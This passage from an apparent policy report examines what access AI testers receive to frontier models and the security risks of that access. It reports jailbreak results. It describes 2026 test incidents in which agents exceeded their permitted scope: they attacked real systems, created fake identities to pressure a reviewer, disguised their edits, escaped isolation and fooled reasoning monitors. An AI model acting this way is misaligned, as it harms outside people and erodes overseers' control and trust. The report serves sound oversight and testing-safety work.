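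| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Llama 4, R1, Qwen3-Max | Nov. 2025 | No entry | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Future of Life Institute |

The survey listed one recent model each for xAI and Z.ai, but both companies reported the highest level of access they had ever given outsiders, which may have involved a different model.

The OpenAI rows outnumber the others largely because OpenAI and its testers publish more about their arrangements. The number of rows doesn't measure how much access each developer gives. SecureBio, for example, could have received a helpful-only version of another company's model under a confidentiality agreement.

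### Fine-tuning before release

The table shows no case of an independent tester fine-tuning a closed frontier model before its release. OpenAI did not let ARC do this in 2023, and the later accounts don't mention it. In the survey, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai all described ways of prompting a model as the highest level of access they had given. A developer that had allowed fine-tuning would probably have mentioned it, but none of the four explicitly said that it hadn't.

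The closest documented case is the gpt-oss study, but OpenAI was preparing to publish that model's weights and did the training itself. Neither SecureBio nor METR chose the training data or decided when to stop training, so no outsider could test whether a different approach would have brought out more capability.

Confidentiality agreements may hide other cases. Still, in May 2026 Apollo Research asked for fine-tuning access as part of a minimum for external testers, along with raw chains of thought, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and the model's internal activations. Apollo has worked with many developers, so its request suggests that this access wasn't routine. It was mainly concerned about models that recognise a test and behave better during it, and it argued that safety training can suppress a tendency to deceive without removing it.

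Apollo wrote the proposal with AVERI, another organisation that works on AI auditing. They believe developers can provide deeper access without revealing trade secrets or weakening security, for example by having testers work in isolated environments. Developers would have to build those environments first, and Apollo and AVERI left the technical details to further research.

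## What government testers received, 2023 to 2026

Unlike METR and SecureBio, government testers can use secret intelligence about who might misuse a model, and they can pass their findings to the agencies that protect critical infrastructure. But in Britain and the United States, developers provide their models voluntarily, so government testers also have to work with whatever version they get.

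### Early promises and two joint tests

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. At the summit, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. American companies also made voluntary promises to the Biden administration. They agreed to share details of their models with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a new division of the Commerce Department, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

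In April 2024, Politico reported that several developers still hadn't given Britain's AI Security Institute their unreleased models. The institute's first technical post on its evaluations gave results from that month, and its *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes the models tested as publicly available.

Access improved later in 2024. On 29 August, US AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. The US and UK institutes then jointly tested one model from each company before release.

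The first was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had a pre-release version for a limited period. The institutes ran separate tests and shared their first findings with Anthropic before the launch.

This version still had its trained refusals. When UK AISI gave the model software tools and asked it to do harmful tasks in one test, it complied with 12.9% of them. Refusals were less of a problem in the published tests of biological ability, because those used ordinary research questions. US AISI used five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical biology. With software tools, the model did slightly better than human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, but much worse on laboratory protocols.

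US AISI said it hadn't tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons or its ability to help with plainly dangerous work. UK AISI tested the model's biology capabilities but didn't publish its findings. The public results therefore provide the least information on the questions where a helpful-only version would have been most useful.

In cybersecurity, both institutes used puzzles in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. With ten attempts at each of UK AISI's puzzles, the model solved 90% of those rated suitable for a technical person without security training, and 36% of those rated suitable for someone in their first few years in the field. On US AISI's set of 40 public puzzles, it solved 32.5% within ten attempts. UK AISI staff also returned to some puzzles the model had failed and gave it hints or edited its output, to find out how little human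 help it needed.

The institutes then tried to break the safeguards. UK AISI used a known type of jailbreak that it had tuned on the previous version of Sonnet. The new version complied with 77.8% of a set of harmful requests on the first attempt and with 97.8% within five attempts. UK AISI scored these answers for compliance only, so the figures don't show whether the harmful advice was correct. But the jailbreak barely affected the model's ability on harmless work. The model scored 60.6% on graduate-level science questions without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it.

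A jailbreak this effective could have served as a rough substitute for a helpful-only version, because it removed most refusals while barely reducing the model's ability. Testers lose this workaround as developers strengthen their safeguards.

US AISI and UK AISI called their findings preliminary and warned against treating them as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. Because they had only brief access to the model, they expected users to find further ways to improve its performance and get past its safeguards. They had also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user with a larger budget might have got better results. Their safeguard tests didn't cover protections outside the AI system.

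The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, used a version with fewer safeguards, but it was also less finished. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that their version lacked "the full set of mitigations" planned for the public release. In describing the test's limits, they didn't specify which mitigations were missing. The model may have refused less often, had fewer filters, or both.

This early version of o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The institutes changed their prompts, added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and ran the full set of tests again. They still thought a version better suited to tool use might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version.

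The cybersecurity results were mixed. o1 solved 45% of US AISI's puzzles within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best other model. It solved 79% of UK AISI's easiest puzzles, compared with 90% for the best other model. The trouble with tools may explain some of that shortfall. ARC had a similar problem with its early versions of GPT-4.

The o1 test also drew on expertise that few private testers could match. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of the model's attempts and gave their opinions on what it might do in real operations.

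### What the British institute asked for

In 2024, UK AISI set out what an independent tester needs from a developer:

- a helpful-only version of the model, alongside the version that the developer intends to deploy;
- the ability to turn the other safeguards on and off;
- access to fine-tuning through the developer's API;
- regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the staff who know the model best;
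- enough time to run the tests, check the results and report back before release.

The first three items concern the version of the model, and UK AISI considered them essential. It was already using better prompts, tools, jailbreaks and fine-tuning to try to bring out hidden abilities, but admitted that these methods fell far short of showing what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

In the technical discussions, UK AISI wanted developers to explain which methods bring out their models' abilities, describe the planned safeguards and share their test results, which UK AISI could use to check its own. It also wanted guarantees that developers wouldn't log its tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train a later model on them, even by accident.

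UK AISI estimated that quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. Thorough testing, with expert red teaming and sometimes trials of how much the model helps people, can take several weeks. Developers often finish a model shortly before release, so UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model. It acknowledged that nobody had worked out how similar the proxy and the final model would have to be. The same question applies to Anthropic's use of an earlier helpful-only version to judge Claude Mythos 5.

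UK AISI also argued that state testers, unlike private groups, can design tests around secret information on national security threats. That is a reason to give governments good access, but it doesn't mean that private testers need less.

### What the British institute later received

British ministers have said more about when UK AISI gets models than about which versions it gets. In October 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models since its founding. He said it tested models before and after release, in voluntary collaboration with developers (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

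Narayan was less forthcoming in January 2026, when a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He declined to give "a running commentary" on access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave much the same answer in March to a question about xAI's Grok (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

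By the summer, the government was more willing to name models. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's newest models, before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Narayan went further on 8 July, when he gave evidence to MPs on the Business and Trade Committee (transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said that UK AISI had evaluated all the recent "core frontier models" from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test these companies' closed models before deployment. He didn't mention xAI or Meta, but that doesn't show that either company had refused.

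Charlie Maynard, a committee member, doubted that this access was good enough. He said that UK AISI could not verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked, and that its results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were only interim because it had little time. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models. He pointed to its results in the developers' safety documents and offered the committee more detail.

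If Maynard was right about GPT-5.5, the gap was in testing the safeguards in the form the public would use, and a helpful-only version wouldn't have filled it. The complaint about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that testers still had too little time two years after UK AISI had asked for more.

The clearest evidence of which safeguards were off comes from late July 2026, when UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of agents built on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. During these tests, some agents took unauthorised actions against real people and systems. UK AISI had disabled both companies' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full capabilities, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). It had therefore obtained the second item on its list from both Anthropic and OpenAI, at least for cybersecurity, but this doesn't show that either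 company supplied a helpful-only version.

The ministers' statements don't establish whether UK AISI has received the other two items, a helpful-only version and fine-tuning access, because "pre-deployment access" could mean access to any version of a model, from the finished product to one that refuses nothing.

MPs had trouble finding out more. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) first asked to meet the institute in July. After almost two months without confirmation, it wrote to the institute's director in September to request an urgent meeting.

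### The American agreements

The US institute became CAISI in June 2025 but kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed agreements the year before. It helped them find security problems in their systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, describes this work in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* and reports that both companies made improvements as a result.

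On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release and to do other research with the companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI plan.

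The announcement also includes the most direct official statement on which version of a model government testers receive. It says developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards" to allow a thorough evaluation of national security risks. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Staff from other parts of government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

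This is good evidence that CAISI regularly gets more than the shipped version. But NIST doesn't name the developers that supply such models, so it's unclear whether all five do or only one or two. Since NIST says only "frequently", some tests may also have been run with every safeguard on.

NIST also does not say which safeguards the developers reduced or removed. That choice can determine whether a tester gets any answers to score, as it did for SecureBio with GPT-5.6 Sol.

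The announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning. An agreement that covers "other research" could include it, and a classified laboratory might be a sensible place to do it, but neither is evidence that CAISI has fine-tuned a closed model. The figure of 40 may include evaluations done after release, and NIST doesn't break it down.

The table summarises what the public record shows about the versions in these tests.

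| Date | Tester | Models | What is public about the version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pre-release version that still refused most harmful tasks | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Dec. 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | o1 | Early version without all the planned safeguards | US AISI and UK AISI |
| By May 2026 | CAISI | More than 40 evaluations, models not named | Safeguards "frequently" reduced or removed | NIST |
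| By July 2026 | UK AISI | Recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI | Access before release, safeguards not specified | Business and Trade Committee |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity filters off | eWEEK |

Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal made it harder to check even that the agreements existed.

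### The halt to American publication

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies a central role in testing models' hacking abilities. It told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring those abilities. The NSA director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

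A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies, so its access to models didn't have to change, but the public would learn less about what it found.

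Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's work and agreed that the government had to protect sensitive systems. But he argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

The halt wasn't complete at first. The centre's page at NIST still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the Wall Street Journal's report. In July, the British AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed leading American models in hacking ability. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna quoted their finding that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive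 cyber operations during the tests.

Both models have public weights, so government testers didn't have to negotiate for a version without refusals, which they have to do for an American company's closed model. Publishing results on a foreign rival's model is also less awkward for a centre that depends on American companies for access.

Khanna (2026) wrote in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, even though the administration's plan told it to study this. He asked why officials had removed the documents on the testing agreements and blocked CAISI's reports, and he also asked about its leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

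By mid-October, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which still include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national security risks. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

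On 12 October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

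Critics fear this will let politicians change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, according to a news agency story carried by ABC News. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House didn't respond to the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

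### The dispute over sharing models with Britain

Britain's access depends on American companies, and in 2026 it also came to depend on the American government. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release. That would have let American testers see the models first and kept UK AISI from starting its tests until the models were public.

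The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed this decision. According to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Reuters had no immediate comment from the companies or Trump's representatives, so the account of both the request and the reversal rests on the Telegraph's reporting.

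Losing early access would have set UK AISI back much more than losing a helpful-only version. With early access, even a tester who has only the version due for release can report a weakness in its safeguards before launch, while there is time to fix it.

In July, three months before the Telegraph's report, Narayan had told MPs that Britain's ability to get models was "very tenuous" and came from the institute's skill, not from any law. He didn't rule out legislation but doubted that it would clearly help, since the companies are based abroad and, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had secured early access by law.

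Developers have a reason to cooperate with UK AISI because its expertise lets it find flaws they missed. That expertise gives them less protection if their own government asks them to stop cooperating. The reversal restored the previous arrangement but did not make it more secure.

### Whether secret government tests can replace independent ones

Governments may now have better access to some models than most private testers do. NIST's statement about reduced or removed safeguards and UK AISI's use of models with their filters off both suggest this. Giving many outside groups the same access might then seem unnecessary, especially if each extra copy of an unguarded model adds a security risk.

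There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one, and a description of a working jailbreak could help people use it before the developer fixed it. Findings can still reduce risk without being published. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that UK AISI helps companies improve their safeguards and shares what it learns with national security agencies, which can then protect critical infrastructure.

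Secrecy about testing methods is harder to defend than secrecy about dangerous details. In the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UK AISI disclosed that it hadn't run some software tasks the intended number of times and might have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model. US AISI and UK AISI also explained how they chose prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. An outside researcher could use this to decide how much to trust the results. If a government tester announces only that it has tested a model, or says nothing, outsiders can't find such mistakes.

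Publication also matters because these institutes have little formal power. Narayan, the minister, agreed with Maynard that Britain couldn't stop a model's release. Transformer argues that the American system for vetting models likewise has little influence over outcomes. A public warning is one of the few ways a tester without a veto can put pressure on a developer, and a tester that can't publish has to rely on private persuasion.

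Government and private testers don't always study the same risks. Under its remit, CAISI favours dangers that it can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks, whereas Apollo Research concentrates on deception. UK AISI covers more of these risks than CAISI's published duties do, including the risk that people lose control of AI systems. But a country that relied only on its government's tests would still depend on one institution's priorities and judgement.

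Independent testers aren't fully open, as METR's experience with confidentiality agreements and redactions shows. Their advantage is that there are several of them, and they can disagree with one another and with the government. Those disagreements are useful only if the testers have comparable access, because otherwise different findings may reflect the model versions they tested rather than the quality of their work.

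Better government access can therefore help protect a country while doing little to help the public judge a developer's claims. Governments could help the public more, without publishing anything dangerous, by stating which version they tested, which safeguards were off, how long they had access and whether they could fine-tune the model. The institutes gave some of this information for o1 in 2024.

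## Security risks of sharing models without safeguards

Developers often give security as a reason for limiting what outside testers receive. A tester's employee could misuse the model, or someone could steal it through the tester. Knowledge of the model's weak points or the developer's trade secrets could leak. The model could also harm outsiders during a test.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert rated most of these risks for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The work was supported by Google and drew on 39 experts. It covered private testers but not government ones. A risk is rated "high" if an attack would be much harder without the kind of access in question, "medium" if the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" if it contributes little.

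| Risk | Asking questions | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model, including fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Getting past the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
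| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that stays open too long | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and sort access only by depth. Querying a helpful-only model therefore gets the same ratings as querying the public product, though the helpful-only model would be far more useful to an attacker. The ratings need adjusting for whichever safeguards are missing.

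### How much each version adds

An employee of an outside tester who wants to do harm gains almost nothing from the shipped version, because anyone can use it once it is on sale. A version without filters adds moderate risk, because its trained refusals still stop many requests. A helpful-only version adds much more risk, because it would give someone building a weapon tailored help at every step. Fine-tuning access can add as much risk or more, because training can remove refusals and improve dangerous skills.

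The main reply to this concern is that few people have such access and the developer can find out who they are. Some developers have also accepted part of this risk by giving vetted customers versions with looser filters, such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue setting and Anthropic's Mythos models, so switching off the same filters for a few testers adds little risk. But this argument doesn't cover helpful-only versions, because the customers' versions are still heavily restricted. Even with Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

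The risk of theft depends mostly on where the weights are. A thief who copies them from a tester has the model permanently. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. If a tester instead uses the model through the developer's servers, a thief can steal only the tester's login. If that login gives access to a helpful-only version, the thief can use it until the developer notices and closes the account.

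Someone with a stolen login can also collect the model's answers in bulk and train another model to imitate it, a method called distillation. This is why Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as medium even for a tester who can only ask the model questions. Paying customers can try this too, so the extra risk from a tester's account comes from its higher usage limits and from answers that the public version would refuse to give.

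Knowledge of weak points leaks mainly from safeguard tests, which use the most protected version. The private firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra could see which stage of its defences had blocked them, and their notes would be useful to an attacker. A tester with a helpful-only version learns nothing about how to beat the filters, but the results show which kinds of harm the model is good at. Hurel and colleagues rate the danger of accidentally exposing test results as high. The developer can limit the damage by fixing each flaw quickly, and other people could still discover any flaws that testers don't find.

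The risk to trade secrets depends on how much access testers get. Details of the training data and methods could help a competitor build a similar model, and Hurel and colleagues rate that risk as high. The raw chain of thought is also useful to anyone training an imitation. But a helpful-only version behind an ordinary interface reveals very little about how the developer built it, so trade secrets are a weak reason for withholding one.

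A model can do harm during a test only if it can act on something outside the test. An agent with hacking tools, an internet connection and no filters might break into a company, while a helpful-only model that just answers multiple-choice questions about viruses can't. Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaviour by the model itself but concentrate on what people might do. Their work came out in May 2026, two months before several models attacked real systems during tests.

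### The incidents of summer 2026

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. From 25 July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. An agent had to break into three connected networks and retrieve hidden text. UK AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. It had also turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would.

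According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took actions on the live internet that exceeded the permitted scope. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the reviewer who had to approve the change, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code.

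One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol reused another agent's exposed login and opened accounts with outside services, then made a server on its test machine reachable from the public internet. Its plan didn't work, and there was no sign that anyone had connected to the server.

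On 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test machines, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only outsiders' vigilance had prevented it.

The other incidents began with a mistake in a test environment at Irregular, a private tester. Irregular had written an exercise in which a model helps a dishonest employee steal from a company's database, and the company's fictional name turned out to match a real website. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, according to OpenAI, but had left the environment connected by mistake. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site, got in through a basic flaw and reached its database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations,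 usually after hundreds of steps.

Anthropic was the first to disclose incidents of this kind, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. It searched for them after OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the AI company Hugging Face. Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The partner was almost certainly Irregular, which traces its own incidents to an issue that a customer disclosed on 30 July.

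In September, Anthropic published a longer review that added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. Unlike the British case, these incidents affected outsiders. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a login leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted some of its records.

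All four models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, but that doesn't make them helpful-only versions. The safeguards Anthropic describes as missing are the kind that includes filters, and it treats the models' behaviour as a failure of their alignment training.

### Missing filters, open internet and confused instructions

The two sets of incidents had some causes in common, but differed in others.

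| | UK AISI's test | Irregular's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity safeguards | Filters off | Off or reduced |
| Internet access | On deliberately | On by mistake |
| Instructions | Listed networks in and out of scope, but no rules for using the internet | Wrongly stated that there was no internet |
| Problem with the exercise | Some prompts made it look impossible | In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website |

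Anthropic checked the records of its three main incidents and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. It also believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the environment as intended. Either precaution might therefore have been enough, but filters would stop the model from doing what a hacking test is meant to measure, while many such tests still work when isolated from the open internet.

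Missing filters also don't explain why most of the British runs went as planned. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went badly (about 21%), compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%), although both models had their filters off and an internet connection. The runs weren't fully independent, because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, but a gap this wide suggests that the models themselves differed. None of the 44 runs with the other five models went badly.

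Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the institute's technical report, which suggests that clearer instructions could have prevented the behaviour in some cases. Anthropic tested this by rerunning its models from points partway through the incidents and changing what they could see. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 kept going despite stronger evidence that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable.

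The models had been told that there was no internet, which gave them a reason to treat the real internet as part of the simulation. These wrong instructions may have done more damage than missing ones. Irregular argues that the models simply mistook a real site for part of the exercise, and that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. Anthropic took a similar view in July, but in September it concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the possible harm.

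Impossible tasks seem to encourage this behaviour. In some of the British runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear solvable only by going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the information they needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation.

Isolation is therefore the strongest single precaution, but it can fail. In OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face, the models escaped from a closed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Newer models may not always be safer in this respect. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But according to a summary of the British institute's September research, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had (AISI's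 list of publications describes the study).

Keeping models away from outside testers wouldn't have removed the risk. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that a partner built but Anthropic regularly ran before releases, and the escape that reached Hugging Face happened in OpenAI's own testing. Developers also have to switch off filters for their own tests. The incidents are good evidence for stricter rules on hacking tests, whoever runs them, but much weaker evidence against giving a biology tester a helpful-only model that only answers written questions.

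### What developers and testers changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the tests had resumed under new conditions. They apply to every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards:

- The test runs in an isolated environment with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model, and the login keys stay outside the environment.
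- Before the real test, the tester has the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved.
- The prompt states what the model may and may not do. It gives instructions, such as "do not access the internet", and avoids claims about the environment that could turn out to be wrong.
- An automatic monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stops the run if it goes out of bounds.

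Testers can still ask for internet access, but Anthropic must first decide with them whether they could reliably catch and stop a model that strays. The conditions make testing more demanding, but testers keep access to versions with reduced safeguards.

On the day of the discovery, UK AISI disabled access to the tested models for all its users, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. In its August report, the institute promised finer control over which parts of the internet an agent can reach, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. On 1 October, the institute published an update, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

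Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual checks and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It had often run thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, which left little time to notice a rare mistake. Irregular plans to publish a white paper on safer testing, but warns that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

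On 4 August, OpenAI promised that in the following weeks it would review how it identifies risky outside tests, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, and when a test has to stop. In that announcement, it didn't propose ending tests with lowered safeguards. A month later, the safety document for GPT-6 Astra reported that Irregular had tested the model without public internet access.

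Irregular's tests of Astra were informative even though they were isolated. Irregular used a larger set of FrontierCyber challenges than before, and Astra solved 86 of the 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Isolation can also make results more reliable. OpenAI adopted an offline version of another hacking test partly because it gives a model fewer ways to cheat.

Anthropic and the British institute also asked METR, another outside tester, to investigate what went wrong in the outside testing. Anthropic's agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks of access to test records and to employees who may share confidential information.

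### Safer ways of giving access

The most common protection is remote access, which means nobody can steal the weights from the tester because the tester never has them. The tester's software sends a prompt over an encrypted connection, the developer's servers run the model, and only the answer comes back. The developer sets up the tester's account to send prompts to a particular version, such as one without filters or a helpful-only one. Testers can also fine-tune a model remotely in this way.

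Giving testers only remote access to a model does not confine the model when it uses tools. The tester's own machine usually runs the model's commands, so the model can reach whatever that machine can reach. In hacking tests, the tester therefore also needs a barrier around the tools, like the one in Anthropic's conditions. The developer can add another barrier by monitoring the model's output and stopping the model before a dangerous command runs.

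Time-limited accounts make a stolen login less useful. The developer gives each person a separate account that opens only the version needed for the test and expires when the test ends. Hurel and colleagues also recommend physical security keys, so that a password alone isn't enough, and regular checks for forgotten accounts. Stolen logins have led to breaches in other industries. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen login tokens from Salesloft, a chatbot supplier, and used them to copy data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their customer records.

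A tester who needs very deep access can work on the developer's premises. The developer provides a copy of the model on a computer with no outside connection, the tester brings the questions, and staff check any files before they are taken off site. This suits tests that examine or change the weights, but it is slow and expensive for small organisations, and the tester has to trust the developer's equipment with its questions.

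A secure enclave can keep the developer's model weights secret from the tester and the tester's questions secret from the developer. It is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer and the tester first agree on the program that will run there. The processor loads the program and produces a signed record of it, which both sides check against the program they agreed on. The developer then sends the key to decrypt the weights, and the tester sends the key to decrypt the questions. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results, such as scores.

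Enclaves have limits too. A frontier model needs many processors working together, all of which would need this protection. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a processor's timing or power use. The tester may also need to read full transcripts to understand a surprising score, but releasing more information from the enclave reduces its protection. An enclave with an open internet connection would not have stopped the incidents of July 2026.

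### Logging and secret questions

Logging is the hardest of these protections to reconcile with independent testing. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers record and review testers' sessions so they can catch an employee who asks for weapon recipes or a thief who is collecting answers in bulk. But this conflicts with the guarantees against logging that UK AISI asked for to keep its questions out of later training, and with the privacy that Anthropic and Google have offered testers.

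The 2026 incidents strengthen the case for keeping records. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. Its first search missed the incident, and it eventually expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. Without these records, the affected company might never have learned who had broken in.

Testers can keep the logs themselves. Under Anthropic's new conditions, the tester monitors its own runs, so the questions can stay with the tester while a record still exists for investigators. This works well for finding accidents but poorly for catching a dishonest tester, who could delete the evidence. The developer could partly address this by recording who used an account, when and how heavily, without storing the text. Such a record would often reveal bulk copying and stolen logins, but not a single dangerous question to a helpful-only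 model.

Automatic monitors that read conversations without saving them are another possible compromise, but they make mistakes. Irregular points out that nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks suspicious. Anthropic also found that monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In the British case, network traffic alerted staff. A record of where data goes may therefore catch some accidents that reading the conversation would miss, and it reveals less about the tester's questions.

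### GPT-6 Astra under tighter security

GPT-6 Astra is a first test of whether stricter security ends outside testers' access to models without safeguards. It is the first OpenAI model that the company has judged to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

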